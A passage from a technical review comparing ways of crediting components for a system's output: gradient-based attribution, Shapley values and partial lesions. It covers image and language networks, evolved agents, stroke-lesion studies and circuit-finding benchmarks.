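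Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, whereas attribution measures how much of the output belongs to it. They see no reason a sensitivity should satisfy completeness, and note that game theorists also use power indices that do not. The value +1 is correct as a sensitivity. But to find the effect of a lesion that moves the unit's activity from −1 to 0, the sensitivity has to be multiplied by the change in activity. Internal influence also depends on a unit's scale, since doubling a unit's output and halving its outgoing weights halves its influence.

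Internal influence still identifies useful units. Leino and colleagues took a layer of 4,096 neurons in an image classifier, kept only those with the strongest positive and negative influence on one class, and set the rest to zero. The original network recognised 14% of the chainsaws in its test images, while the reduced network recognised 71% and never labelled anything else a chainsaw. Keeping the most active neurons instead gave 21%. They tried many values for the number of neurons to keep and picked the best, which inflates the results for both reduced networks.

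Gradient times activation includes the scale but is computed only at the intact state, so it misses saturated units. If y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1), then at x = 1 the gradient is zero and the unit gets no credit, while its conductance is 1. The measure can also be too large. If y = x and the output is ReLU(y − 1), then at x = 1.1 the output is 0.1, but the gradient is 1 and the unit gets a credit of 1.1. Both examples are from Dhamdhere and colleagues, with a slip in each corrected here.

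For the network with h1 = x, h2 = x² and F = h1·h2, the measures compare as follows at x = 1:

| Measure | h1 | h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Both units scaled together | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Internal influence | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss from removing the unit alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### The ablation test of 2018

In a 2018 preprint, Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance and three of the other measures with real ablations. They first used an image classifier with 5,484 filters and 100 photographs from the ImageNet collection. For each photograph and each measure, they selected the ten highest-scoring filters, switched them off one at a time, and recorded how far the score of the network's chosen label fell. In a second experiment, they applied the measures to the 256 filters of the sentiment network on 100 sentences.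 The table shows the correlation between each measure and the loss from single ablations.

| Measure | Image classifier | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

They attribute the negative correlation for internal influence to the scaling factors that measure leaves out, one of which was mostly negative in the sentiment network.

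Gradient times activation beat conductance in both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, because removing filters one at a time is much like computing a gradient in discrete steps. That argument doesn't always hold. A filter's ablation loss is its activity times the average gradient between zero and its normal activity, with everything else intact, whereas gradient times activation uses only the gradient at the upper end of that range. The two match if the output is a straight line in that filter's activity, but they can differ widely otherwise, as in some of the earlier examples. In the table, every component is at full strength and the intact outcome is 1.

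| System | Loss from removing component 1 | Gradient times activation of component 1 | Aumann–Shapley credit of component 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1·t2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Backup pair | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One saturated unit, min(1, 2·t1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Enzyme chain with resistances 1, 2 and 7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the enzyme chain, gradient times activation equals the Aumann–Shapley credit and is far from the ablation loss, so the test does not automatically favour gradient times activation. The correlation of 0.92 suggests that most of the selected filters in this network had a nearly linear effect on the score between zero and their normal activity. Gradient times activation was the better choice for predicting single ablations.

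Dhamdhere and colleagues are right, however, that the test cannot show which measure divides the credit best. A measure that overlooks backups would pass it perfectly, as the backup pair in the table shows. The test also penalises conductance for its reference state, because ablation set a filter's activity to zero, whereas conductance counts from the filter's activity on the baseline image, which may not be zero.

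For each photograph, they also switched off filters cumulatively, in order of conductance, until the network changed its answer. This took 3.7 filters on average and at most 16, and only three photographs needed more than ten. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only five photographs. This is strong evidence for conductance over internal influence, but they do not report the same count for gradient times activation, which had done best on single ablations.

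### Later tests

The 2019 conference version dropped the ablation test and kept a different one from the preprint. For four sets of five image labels, Dhamdhere and colleagues selected the filters with the highest credit and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With five filters, the classifier was right 69% of the time when they selected by conductance, 57% by gradient times activation, and 49% by internal influence. With 20 filters, conductance's lead over gradient times activation was smaller, at 88% to 84%. In a similar test on classifying questions with five filters, accuracy was 87% for conductance, 73% for gradient times activation, and 81% for internal influence. These results show that filters with high conductance carry information about the label, but not how much the network would lose without them.

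Shrikumar and colleagues returned to ablation, but lesioned many neurons at once. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they took the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activity differed most from its value on a black image, and reset each one to its black-image value. They then compared the change in the output with the sum of the neurons' credits.

| Method | Average error, first layer | Average error, second layer |
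|---|---|---|
| Neuron integrated gradients | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| Gradient times difference from the black image | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The first two methods gave almost the same results, and raising the number of integration steps from 10 to 100 made no notable difference. A likely reason is the special case above, in which the gradients stay constant along the path from a zero baseline. Networks of this kind come close to it if their constant terms are small. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that the two methods may differ in other cases, because saturation affects the gradient method. DeepLIFT was more accurate and took 15 seconds, against 564 for neuron integrated gradients with ten steps, but it has the drawback that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out.

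Gradients have a good record of predicting the effects of single ablations, but they did poorly in *Shannon observables* (2025). The paper used small digit classifiers with three hidden layers of five neurons each, trained ten times. It lesioned each neuron individually and measured the drop in accuracy. Taylor saliency, which usually means the size of gradient times activation, had rank correlations with the damage of only 0.21, 0.20 and 0.30 in the three layers. With the layers pooled, the correlation was −0.30, so ranking neurons across layers by saliency would have tended to put the less important ones first. The paper's own measure reached correlations of 0.47 to 0.83. The outcome was accuracy on a whole test set, and a small change in a neuron may alter every score without changing any answer. Removing one of five neurons is also a large lesion, which a gradient at the intact state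 may not predict.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) treats a network's filters as players, estimates their binary Shapley values by ablating them in random orders, and reports that these values find the most important filters more effectively than conductance does. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one reviewer called the comparison unfair because the paper used 25,000 images to compute the Shapley values but only 100 to compute conductance, which is less than one image per class. The reviewer also called the reported running times misleading, since the method of Shrikumar and colleagues computes conductance much faster.

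## Partial lesions in brains and simulated agents

Neuroscientists don't have gradients for a brain, so they have to silence tissue and measure the result, or study existing damage. An experimenter can lesion a simulated agent as freely as any other program, but judges it by its behaviour, as with an animal.

### Lesions as noisy channels

Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, asks what neuroscience can learn from agents whose neural networks come from simulated evolution. An algorithm repeatedly copies the networks of the most successful agents with random changes until the agents do well at a task such as finding food. Nobody designs the resulting network, or neurocontroller, so researchers have to work out what each neuron does, much as neuroscientists do with brains.

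*Who Does What?*, by Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, introduced an algorithm that estimates contributions from a small set of lesions and predicts performance under others. Functional contribution analysis, a later method by Aharonov-Barki and colleagues, has the same aim. In outline, it gives each neuron a weight and predicts performance as an increasing function of the total weight of the intact neurons, using the weights and function that predict best.

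These weights depended strongly on how the experimenter disrupted the lesioned neurons. Keinan, Meilijson and Ruppin (2003), in *Controlled analysis of neurocontrollers with informational lesioning*, therefore developed a lesion of adjustable strength, which they treat as a noisy channel between a neuron and the rest of the network. The noise can range from severe to arbitrarily slight.

Random flips make a rarely active on/off neuron fire too often. To avoid this, the noise can instead replace the neuron's state, with probability q, by a random draw that is "on" as often as the neuron normally is. The average firing rate then stays the same at every lesion strength, and at q = 1 the output carries no information about the neuron's true state.

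Keinan and colleagues found that functional contribution analysis predicted unseen lesions more accurately when the lesions were smaller. If the unseen lesions are as small as the ones used for fitting, calculus explains much of this. Close to the intact state, any smooth response function is nearly a straight line in each participation level, so the losses from separate lesions nearly add up. For F = t1·t2², adding the two single losses to predict the joint loss gives these results:

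| Reduction of each component | Sum of the two single losses | Loss when both are reduced | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.875 | 43% |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.271 | 7% |
| 1% | 0.0299 | 0.0297 | 0.7% |

Functional contribution analysis can predict the effects of lesions better than simply adding the components' contributions, because it applies an increasing function to the sum, which can account for some interactions. But accurate predictions for small lesions do not guarantee accurate predictions for large ones.

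Very small lesions also revealed neurons' long-term effects on the network. To see how, suppose an agent's score is the share of time steps on which it acts correctly. An error in neuron A makes the agent act incorrectly only on the current step, while an error in neuron B, which holds a memory, makes it act incorrectly on the current step and the next 99.

| Probability of an error per step | Steps spoilt by lesioning A | Steps spoilt by lesioning B | Ratio |
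|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | 63 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 95 |

With a strong lesion, B makes errors so often that their after-effects overlap, and most errors have no additional effect on the score, but with a slight lesion, the errors are far enough apart that each one has its full effect.

The ratio in the last column approaches 100, which illustrates how the contribution values tended to approach limits as lesions shrank. Keinan and colleagues take these limits to reflect each neuron's importance in the intact network. A strong lesion can push the network into a state it never normally enters, and the contributions then reflect that state.

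If lesion strength is measured in lost information, only the relative contributions have such a limit. For a neuron that is on half of the time, an error rate of 1.3% destroys 10% of the information, and an error rate of 0.086% destroys 1%. Losing a tenth as much information therefore takes only a fifteenth as many errors, and the damage per lost bit shrinks towards zero as the lesion weakens.

Measuring the effect of a small lesion also takes many trials. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of 0.2 between trials, measuring a loss of 0.1 to within 10% takes about 400 trials, and measuring a loss of 0.01 with the same relative precision takes about 40,000. Running that many trials is feasible with a simulated agent but rarely with an animal.

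### The limit of small lesions is not an average along the path

The limit of small lesions depends only on the derivatives ∂F/∂tᵢ at the intact state, where every level is 1. The Aumann–Shapley value averages the same derivatives along the straight path from 0 to 1. In the memory example, if a step succeeds only when neither neuron's errors have spoilt it, the success rate is a product of powers, and both methods credit B with 100 times as much as A.

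The limit of small lesions and the Aumann–Shapley method disagree for the system with spare capacity, F = min(1, t1 + 2·t2). In the intact state the supply is 3 and the system needs only 1, so both derivatives are zero. The limit of small lesions therefore gives zero credit to both components, whereas the Aumann–Shapley credits are 1/3 and 2/3.

Lesioning both components equally has no effect until each has lost two thirds of its strength. Ever smaller lesions will never reveal the effect of larger ones, because they move away from the range where the components matter. If the investigator divides each contribution by the total, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and random variation between trials will determine the result.

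The two zeros are still useful to someone monitoring a healthy system, because they show that moderate wear in either component is harmless. They do not show that the system would still work if both components were lost.

*Learning Functional Specialisation for Bimanual Robotic Control* (2026) uses a different kind of graded lesion on the trained controllers for the left and right sides of a two-armed robot. The lesion multiplies a controller's outgoing communication signal and its contribution to movement by a retained gain γ, so γ = 0 disables the whole controller. The intact and lesioned robots face matched trials with the same random disturbances to their movements. Much of the random variation then cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which makes the effects of small lesions easier to measure.

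The experiment compares the intact robot with a robot that has a lesion on one side. Turning down one controller while the other stays intact cannot give an Aumann–Shapley credit, which requires lowering both together. Computing that credit for two controllers would take only three evaluations per level, or 30 for ten levels.

The robot study does not treat the size of the loss as an independent measure of specialisation. This precaution is sensible for any task that needs two hands, because disabling either controller can stop the task completely, whichever does the more specialised work.

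### Reversible inactivation

Cooling a patch of an animal's cortex silences it temporarily, so an experimenter can test several combinations of lesions in one animal. *Fair localization of function via multi-lesion analysis* (2004) applies multi-perturbation Shapley analysis to both cooling and permanent lesions in a study of spatial attention in cats. Keinan and colleagues suggest in their other 2004 paper that the method would also suit laser ablation of neurons and transcranial magnetic stimulation, which disrupts the cortex through the skull. Cooling could in principle be graded, but the Shapley formula only handles regions that are on or off.

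Experiments on cats also show why lesions have to be combined. Zavaglia and colleagues cite work in which silencing both sides of the brain reversed visual neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space. They also describe the Sprague effect, in which damage to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, partly restores vision lost through damage to the visual cortex on the opposite side. A common explanation is that the two sides compete and an imbalance between them causes the deficit.

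*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* represents this kind of competition with the formula

F = 2·t1·t2 / (t1² + t2²)

and sets F to 1 when both regions are completely lesioned. Reducing one region to half strength lowers performance to 0.8, and removing it lowers performance to 0. Reducing both equally has no effect. On the straight path, t1 = t2 throughout, so performance is always 1 and both Aumann–Shapley credits are zero. The binary Shapley values are also zero, because the first region restored lowers performance by 1 and the second raises it by 1. So is the limit of small lesions, since a 10% reduction of one region costs only about 0.6%.

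All three measures therefore miss two regions that can each abolish the function when lesioned alone, but the interaction that Kaufman and colleagues compute detects them. The pair as a unit is worth 0 and each region is worth −1 when the other is gone, so the interaction is 0 − (−1) − (−1) = 2. Cooling the two sides by different amounts would show directly that the function depends on the balance between them.

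### What a threshold does to stroke data

Strokes cause graded lesions that researchers don't choose. A scan shows what percentage of each region a patient has lost, and the patients' scores are the outcomes. Multi-perturbation Shapley analysis needs scores for whole lesions, which a model trained on the patients' data usually has to predict. The model can use the percentages as they are or after a threshold converts them to zeros and ones.

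If a region's threshold is 6%, a patient who has lost 7% of it and one who has lost 90% both count as lesioned, while a patient who has lost 5% counts as intact. Patients with different scans can therefore have identical lesion patterns but different scores, and the model cannot account for the difference in scores.

Setting a separate threshold for each region creates another problem. In 148 patients with acute strokes, Zavaglia and colleagues found that large structures such as the lobes of the cortex typically lost a small percentage of their volume, while small structures deep in the brain lost more. If each region's threshold is its median damage, a frontal lobe labeled "lesioned" may therefore be nearly intact, while a deep structure with the same label may be mostly gone.

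Suppose that performance is the average of two regions' participation levels, so the regions are equally important. If "lesioned" means a loss of 10% in one region and 60% in the other, the recorded losses are 0.05 and 0.30. The second region gets six times the credit only because strokes damage it more thoroughly. In the study, deep regions such as the caudate nucleus were among the strongest contributors, along with the frontal and parietal lobes. Strokes damage the deep regions more thoroughly, which may explain part of their large contribution.

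Zavaglia and colleagues tested whether the percentages or the zeros and ones better predicted a patient's score on a standard scale of stroke severity. They predicted each patient's score from the other patients' data and counted a prediction as correct if it was within three points of the actual score. Scores in the sample ran from 0 to 21.

| Training data (median threshold) | Correct, left-sided strokes | Correct, right-sided strokes | Typical error, left | Typical error, right |
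|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 57% | 52% | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Zeros and ones | 54% | 53% | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Shuffled scores (chance) | 36% | 34% | – | – |

The model trained on percentages predicted slightly better overall, but with either kind of data the typical error was more than five points, which is large on this scale. Zavaglia and colleagues still preferred the zeros and ones. For the 256 combinations of whole lesions, the predictions of the model trained on percentages clustered at a few values and depended less clearly on how many regions were intact.

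A likely reason is that almost nobody in the sample had lost an entire lobe, so the model had to extrapolate far beyond its data to predict those combinations. Training on zeros and ones avoids the mismatch by relabelling moderate damage as complete damage, which hides the extrapolation without removing it. Zavaglia and colleagues suggest training on zeros and ones if the sample is large and on percentages if it is small, because applying a threshold to a small sample discards too many distinct patterns.

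### Simulations with a known answer

Nobody knows how much each brain area truly contributes to a real patient's performance, so data from real patients cannot show which credits are right. *Ground-truth validation* therefore combines the real lesions of 581 stroke patients across 41 brain areas with simulated scores. A single area determines performance in 41 models, and a pair of areas does in 50 others.

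Performance depends on the intact fraction of the chosen areas in the graded models, and on whether damage to those areas exceeds the median in the binary models. Paired areas interact through synergy (both are needed), redundancy (either is enough) or mutual inhibition.

The study compares Shapley analysis with three other methods. Lesion-symptom mapping tests, for each area, whether patients with damage there score worse than patients without it. Lesion-symptom correlation uses ranks instead of that yes-or-no split. Multi-area pattern prediction trains a model on all areas and measures how much worse it gets when one area is left out. The table gives the percentage of areas that each method correctly classified as contributing or not contributing, with the binary result before the graded one.

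| Method | One area | Two areas, synergy | Two areas, redundancy | Two areas, inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion-symptom correlation | 33 / 29 | 22 / 19 | 39 / 19 | 41 / 23 |
| Lesion-symptom mapping | 48 / 46 | 35 / 33 | 47 / 33 | 47 / 45 |
| Pattern prediction | 100 / 96 | 100 / 53 | 98 / 52 | 95 / 79 |
| Shapley analysis | 100 / 95 | 100 / 59 | 93 / 64 | 95 / 94 |

The methods that analyse one area at a time perform poorly in both settings. Arteries supply several neighbouring areas, so a stroke that destroys the true source usually damages its neighbours too, and these methods identify all of them as sources. Correcting lesion-symptom mapping for the total size of the lesion raised its accuracy to 71% in the binary single-area models and 62% in the graded ones.

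The other two methods lost accuracy in the graded models, in some cases nearly half of it, but much of this loss came from small errors. In the graded synergy models, Shapley analysis gave some credit to about half of the areas that contributed nothing, but together these errors came to only 18% on the study's normalised scale. The predictions came from a regression tree, which sorts patients by a series of cut-offs. A tree can reproduce a yes-or-no score with a couple of cut-offs and then stop. A continuous score always leaves some variation to explain, so the tree probably kept splitting on areas unrelated to the outcome.

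The analysis of the binary models also started from the correct definition of "lesioned", which no clinician has, because it converted the lesion data with the same threshold that had generated the scores. The study does not show what happens when a brain responds gradually and the investigator applies a threshold anyway, as is usual with real patients.

These simulations also cannot show whether partial lesions would give better credits than full ones. The single-area score is the participation level, graded synergy is t1·t2, and graded redundancy is the average of t1 and t2. These functions are all multilinear, so the binary Shapley and Aumann–Shapley values agree on them. The two values also agree for graded inhibition, where both are zero. A test of the difference would need a function such as t1·t2².

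For inhibition, the Shapley value of both areas is exactly zero in the binary and graded models when the predictions are correct and all possible orders of restoration are used. Yet Shapley analysis identified the contributing areas in 96% of the binary cases. The study sampled orders at random and seems to have counted any non-zero credit as a detection, so the method probably found these areas because its estimates differed from the true value of zero.

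Random noise greatly increased the share of credit that went to the wrong areas. In the binary redundancy models, Shapley analysis gave the wrong areas 12% of the credit without noise, 23% with 10% noise and 53% with 50% noise. For pattern prediction, the share rose from 1% to about 95% at either noise level. The study added noise only to binary models, so it cannot show how accurate the methods would be on noisy graded scores, which are what hospitals collect.

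### Graded lesions and a yes-or-no deficit

*Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* trains a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the percentage of damage in 150 regions and tracts, plus one extra component for the rest of the brain. The forest predicts whether a patient has any weakness in the left arm or leg, using data from 272 patients examined six months after their strokes. The Shapley analysis then uses the forest's predictions for whole lesions, in which each component is either intact or completely damaged. It samples 1,000 random orders of the components and repeats the procedure on 1,000 resampled sets of patients. The study moves regions with little credit into the "rest of the brain" step by step, until only a few remain.

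Three pathways in the right hemisphere remained in the results: the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract and a tract that links the cortex to the cerebellum. The first two are well-established routes for movement signals, so the result is plausible. The primary motor cortex was not among the results, which may be because patients recovered during the six months or because few had damage there.

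The forest predicted 95% of the outcomes correctly, compared with the study's chance level of 80%, obtained by shuffling the outcomes. But only 30 of the 272 patients had left-sided weakness, so always answering "no weakness" would have been right 89% of the time. The forest beat that by a much smaller margin.

The motor study lists the switch from graded training data to binary test states as a limitation. It reports no version trained on zeros and ones, so it can't show whether the percentages helped. The outcome was also binary, so slight weakness counted the same as severe weakness.

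For nerve tracts, the percentage of volume damaged may be the wrong measure of a partial lesion. A small stroke that cuts straight across a tract can disconnect nearly all of its fibres while destroying only a few per cent of its volume. The motor study measured the percentage of volume damaged, and reports that patients with small lesions in a region could have deficits, as patients with large ones did. *Game theoretical mapping of white matter contributions to visuospatial attention* (Toba, Zavaglia and colleagues, 2020) instead used an atlas of the brain's tracts to estimate the percentage of each tract that a stroke had disconnected, which is closer to the quantity that should matter.

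Toba and colleagues analysed 11 tracts in 25 patients who took up to three tests of attention to the left and right sides of space. Two tracts contributed positively to all three tests, and one, the front part of the cingulum, contributed negatively: damage to it was associated with better performance. However, 11 tracts have 2,048 combinations of whole lesions, so nearly all of the scores used to calculate these contributions were predictions, even if the damage to each tract was measured well.

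### Starting from the patient's own lesion

None of these stroke studies shows that graded lesion sizes improved the inferred contributions. They all face the problem that the Shapley formula requires outcomes for complete lesions, which few patients have. An investigator could instead explain an individual patient's deficit using a path from that patient's measured damage to the intact state.

Suppose the outcome is F = t1·t2², where t1 and t2 are the intact fractions of regions 1 and 2, and a patient has 80% of region 1 and 60% of region 2. The patient's outcome is 0.288, a loss of 0.712 from the intact value of 1. The straight path from the patient's state to the intact one attributes 0.13 of the loss to region 1 and 0.58 to region 2. The binary Shapley value between the same two states, which restores each region in one step, gives 0.14 and 0.58. Starting from complete lesions of both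 regions, the straight path gives 1/3 and 2/3, while the binary Shapley value gives 1/2 each.

Most of the improvement in this example comes from using a realistic starting point, and very little from following the straight path. The approach still needs a response function fitted to many patients, but the function only has to be accurate for the amounts of damage that strokes commonly cause.

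## Partial ablation in trained neural networks

Artificial networks remove most of the obstacles that stroke researchers face. Anyone with a copy of a language model can lesion any of its components, wholly or partly, alone or in combination, on thousands of inputs. The main limit is the number of components. GPT-2-small has 32,491 connections between its attention heads and other units, and testing each one takes a separate run of the model. Much of the work on partial ablation in language models is meant to avoid those runs.

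### Attribution patching

The usual full lesion is activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on a matched input. If the original ("clean") sentence ends "John gave a bottle of milk to" and the answer is "Mary", the matched ("corrupted") sentence might change that "John" to "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The outcome M is often the difference between the two names' scores. The component's clean activity is participation level 1 and its corrupted activity is level 0.

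Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed attribution patching in 2023 as a cheaper estimate. If a is the clean activity and δ is the change from clean to corrupted, the estimate is

estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · δ

One backward pass gives the gradient for every component. The method extends a straight line from the intact state to the fully lesioned state, using the slope of the response curve at the intact state, so it is gradient times activation with a different baseline. The estimate is exact if the curve is straight. For component 2 of t1·t2², with component 1 intact, the slope is 2, so the estimated loss is 2, while the true loss is 1. As before, a saturated component gets an estimate of 0.

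Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error into a term for the curvature of M along the replacement and a smaller remainder. The curvature term takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass. For the curve t2², this term equals the missing amount, so the corrected estimate is 1. They also divide the curvature term by the original estimate to get a reliability score, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. An investigator can then screen all components with little computation and correct only the doubtful ones.

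A curvature correction cannot fix an estimate made deep inside a flat region. For example, a component with the response curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5))) is flat near both ends and steep in the middle. At t = 1, the estimated loss is 0.0009, but the true loss is almost exactly 1. The reliability score is about 10, so the method flags the component, but the correction raises the estimate only to 0.01.

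For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the replacement into several steps and correct the estimate at each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. In their hardest setting, the stepwise correction was more accurate than integrated gradients and took less than a third of the computation. They also tested earlier fixes that use only the curvature of the component's own activation function. That curvature had a correlation of only 0.04 with the curvature of the whole network, and correcting with it gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

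In this work, the partial states are a computing aid. As with the knowledge neurons in BERT, lesioning one component gradually while the others stay clean only reproduces the effect of replacing it fully. The attribution differs only when several components are varied together.

### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Moving everything together is the idea behind the method of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. They score the connections, or edges, between components in order to find a circuit, which is a small part of the network that performs a task by itself. Their method, EAP-IG, works as follows:

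1. Run the model on the clean and the corrupted sentence, and record each component's output on both.
2. Blend the vectors that represent the words of the two sentences, at k/m of the way from corrupted to clean, for k = 1, ..., m.
3. Run the model forward and backward on each blend, and record the gradient of the loss with respect to every component's input.
4. Average these gradients over the m blends.
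5. For the edge from component u to component v, multiply the change in u's output by the average gradient at v's input.

With m = 1, the only blend is the clean sentence, and the method reduces to edge attribution patching (EAP). Hanna and colleagues use m = 5 and find that any number above 2 works about equally well. They suggest that integrated gradients needs fewer points here than usual because circuit finding may not require accurate estimates, and because a clean and a corrupted sentence are probably closer together than a photograph and a black image.

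Averaging also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the loss. KL divergence measures how far the lesioned model's predictions are from the intact model's. Its minimum is at the intact state, so its gradient there is zero, and EAP, which uses only that gradient, would give every edge a score of 0. The blends lie away from the minimum and have useful gradients.

To build a circuit, Hanna and colleagues start from the model's output and repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those feeding the circuit so far. They test the circuit by corrupting every edge outside it. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model on corrupted input.

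They compared EAP-IG with EAP and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2-small. On choosing the right name, circuits from exact patching soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at 0.6. On matching a country to its capital, EAP-IG beat EAP by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the input to the first processing layer. When EAP-IG used the task's own measure, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's throughout.

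The gain came from picking out the few most important edges more accurately, not from estimating single lesions better. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects, and more strongly than EAP's did, but its errors were not consistently smaller and it ranked the full list of edges less accurately. Agreement with a known circuit was also a poor guide to faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit containing 90% of the components in the manually found circuit for the name task had a faithfulness of 0.

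### Moving the inputs or moving the activations

A second version, from Samuel Marks and colleagues, leaves the input clean and moves the components' outputs from their corrupted to their clean values, one layer at a time. All components in a layer move together, so they follow the straight path through that layer's participation levels. Each layer needs its own set of runs, so the computation grows with the number of layers.

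The input version multiplies the total change in a unit's activity by the average gradient, so it is internal influence times that change, which is not quite conductance. In the earlier network with h1 = x, h2 = x² and output h1·h2, moving the activations credits each unit with 1/2, while moving the inputs credits h1 with 1/3 and h2 with 1/2. The input version lacks completeness because its credits add up to 5/6 instead of 1. This does little harm in circuit finding, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

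Hanna and colleagues found the two versions about equally faithful across their six tasks. They also tried averaging just two gradients, one on the clean sentence and one on the corrupted sentence. EAP-IG beat this average on only one task, subject-verb agreement.

### The benchmark results

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared these scores on four language models and four kinds of task in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They built circuits of many sizes from each method's scores and plotted faithfulness against size. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and 1. A lower CMD is better and means that the circuits behave more like the whole model. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. A higher CPR is better and means that the circuits perform the task more strongly, even if they outperform the whole model.

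The table gives CMD and then CPR for the three combinations of model and task on which they ran every method. The last column averages their results over all 11 combinations.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one edge at a time | 0.02 / 2.30 | 0.49 / 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.85 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 / 1.20 | 0.15 / 0.26 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.08 / 0.93 |
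| EAP-IG, moving inputs | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 | 0.07 / 1.56 |
| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.03 / 1.82 | 0.01 / 1.63 | 0.05 / 0.77 | 0.09 / 1.30 |
| Trained masks (UGS) | 0.03 / 0.97 | 0.03 / 0.98 | 0.20 / 1.17 | – |
| Random scores | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.72 / 0.27 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that moving the inputs works best on average. It improves on EAP by two thirds on CPR, but the two are nearly equal on CMD, where most of the difference comes from one combination, Qwen on the name task. When the benchmark scored neurons instead of edges, integrated gradients improved CMD in 10 of the 11 combinations.

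Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 but did badly on Qwen and on a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. On that network, a method scores 1 if it ranks every true edge above every false one. Exact patching scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random scores, while moving the activations scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did badly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each edge with all the others intact, whereas a circuit has to work with most edges corrupted.

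A later test gives some support to the second explanation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition on the same benchmark. One entry scored whole routes from input to output by removing each route exactly. Like exact patching, it did very well on GPT-2's name task (CMD 0.02) and poorly on Qwen's (CMD 0.57). Both methods test one thing at a time, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

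The best CPR results came from an entry that averaged EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a set of trained masks. It scored 2.43 on the name task with GPT-2 and 1.88 with Qwen. Another entry kept EAP-IG's scores but discarded edges whose sign changed after resampling the data, and it did especially well on CMD. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on the measure. Small leads mean little here, because the baseline rows in their tables match the benchmark's main results rather than its figures for the private test data. The version of EAP-IG that moves the inputs has a CPR of 1.63 on the name task with Qwen in the main results and 1.73 on the private data, so two entries that scored 1.71 beat the first figure but not the second.

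The benchmark shows that selecting circuits by scores from joint partial states can work better than selecting them by scores from full lesions of single edges. It does not include a comparison with scores from joint full lesions, because none of its methods estimates the binary Shapley value.

### Scores fitted to many lesions

Shah and colleagues use joint full lesions without the Shapley formula. Their method, COAR, described earlier, fits a score to each component from many random ablations and predicts the outcome by summing the scores of the intact components. They tested it on language models and three image classifiers: two filter-based networks, with 2,306 and 22,720 filters, and a vision transformer with 82,944 components. They ran between 50,000 and 200,000 random ablations on each image classifier.

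They then ablated new random sets and correlated the predicted outcomes with the real ones. COAR had the highest average correlation in all three image classifiers, whatever fraction of components they ablated. It beat conductance, internal influence, the loss from removing each component alone, and a gradient estimate of that loss. A simple sum can therefore predict the effect of large joint lesions in these networks. But the comparison favours COAR because it was fitted to ablations of the same kind as those in the test, while the gradient methods used none.

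Shah and colleagues report that COAR can also estimate scores under other ablation methods. The choice of method affects the scores. Suppose an investigator either removes or halves components, lesioning each independently with probability 0.1, and fits the scores to the results. For t1·t2², removal gives both components a score of 0.90, but halving gives component 1 a score of 0.46 and component 2 a score of 0.71, because halving component 2 does more damage. For a backup pair, removal gives each component a score of only 0.1, because the other is usually at full strength and compensates completely. Halving lowers each score to 0.025, which makes backups even harder to detect.

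### How the output responds between the two ends

The number of partial states needed depends on the shape of the response curve. The steep curve above is a hard case because it is flat at both ends. The average of its clean and corrupted gradients is 0.0009, although the true change is 1. Five evenly spaced points give 0.86 and ten give 1.00.

If most components in a language model responded in this way, averaging the two end gradients would fail. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, the average nearly matched EAP-IG, which suggests that the important edges usually have a clear slope at at least one end. Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight responses between the clean and the swapped activity in their true-or-false task. Both results come from pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, so they are weak evidence about larger changes. In the earlier study of sparse autoencoder features,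 which started from zero activity, some runs needed more than 128 points.

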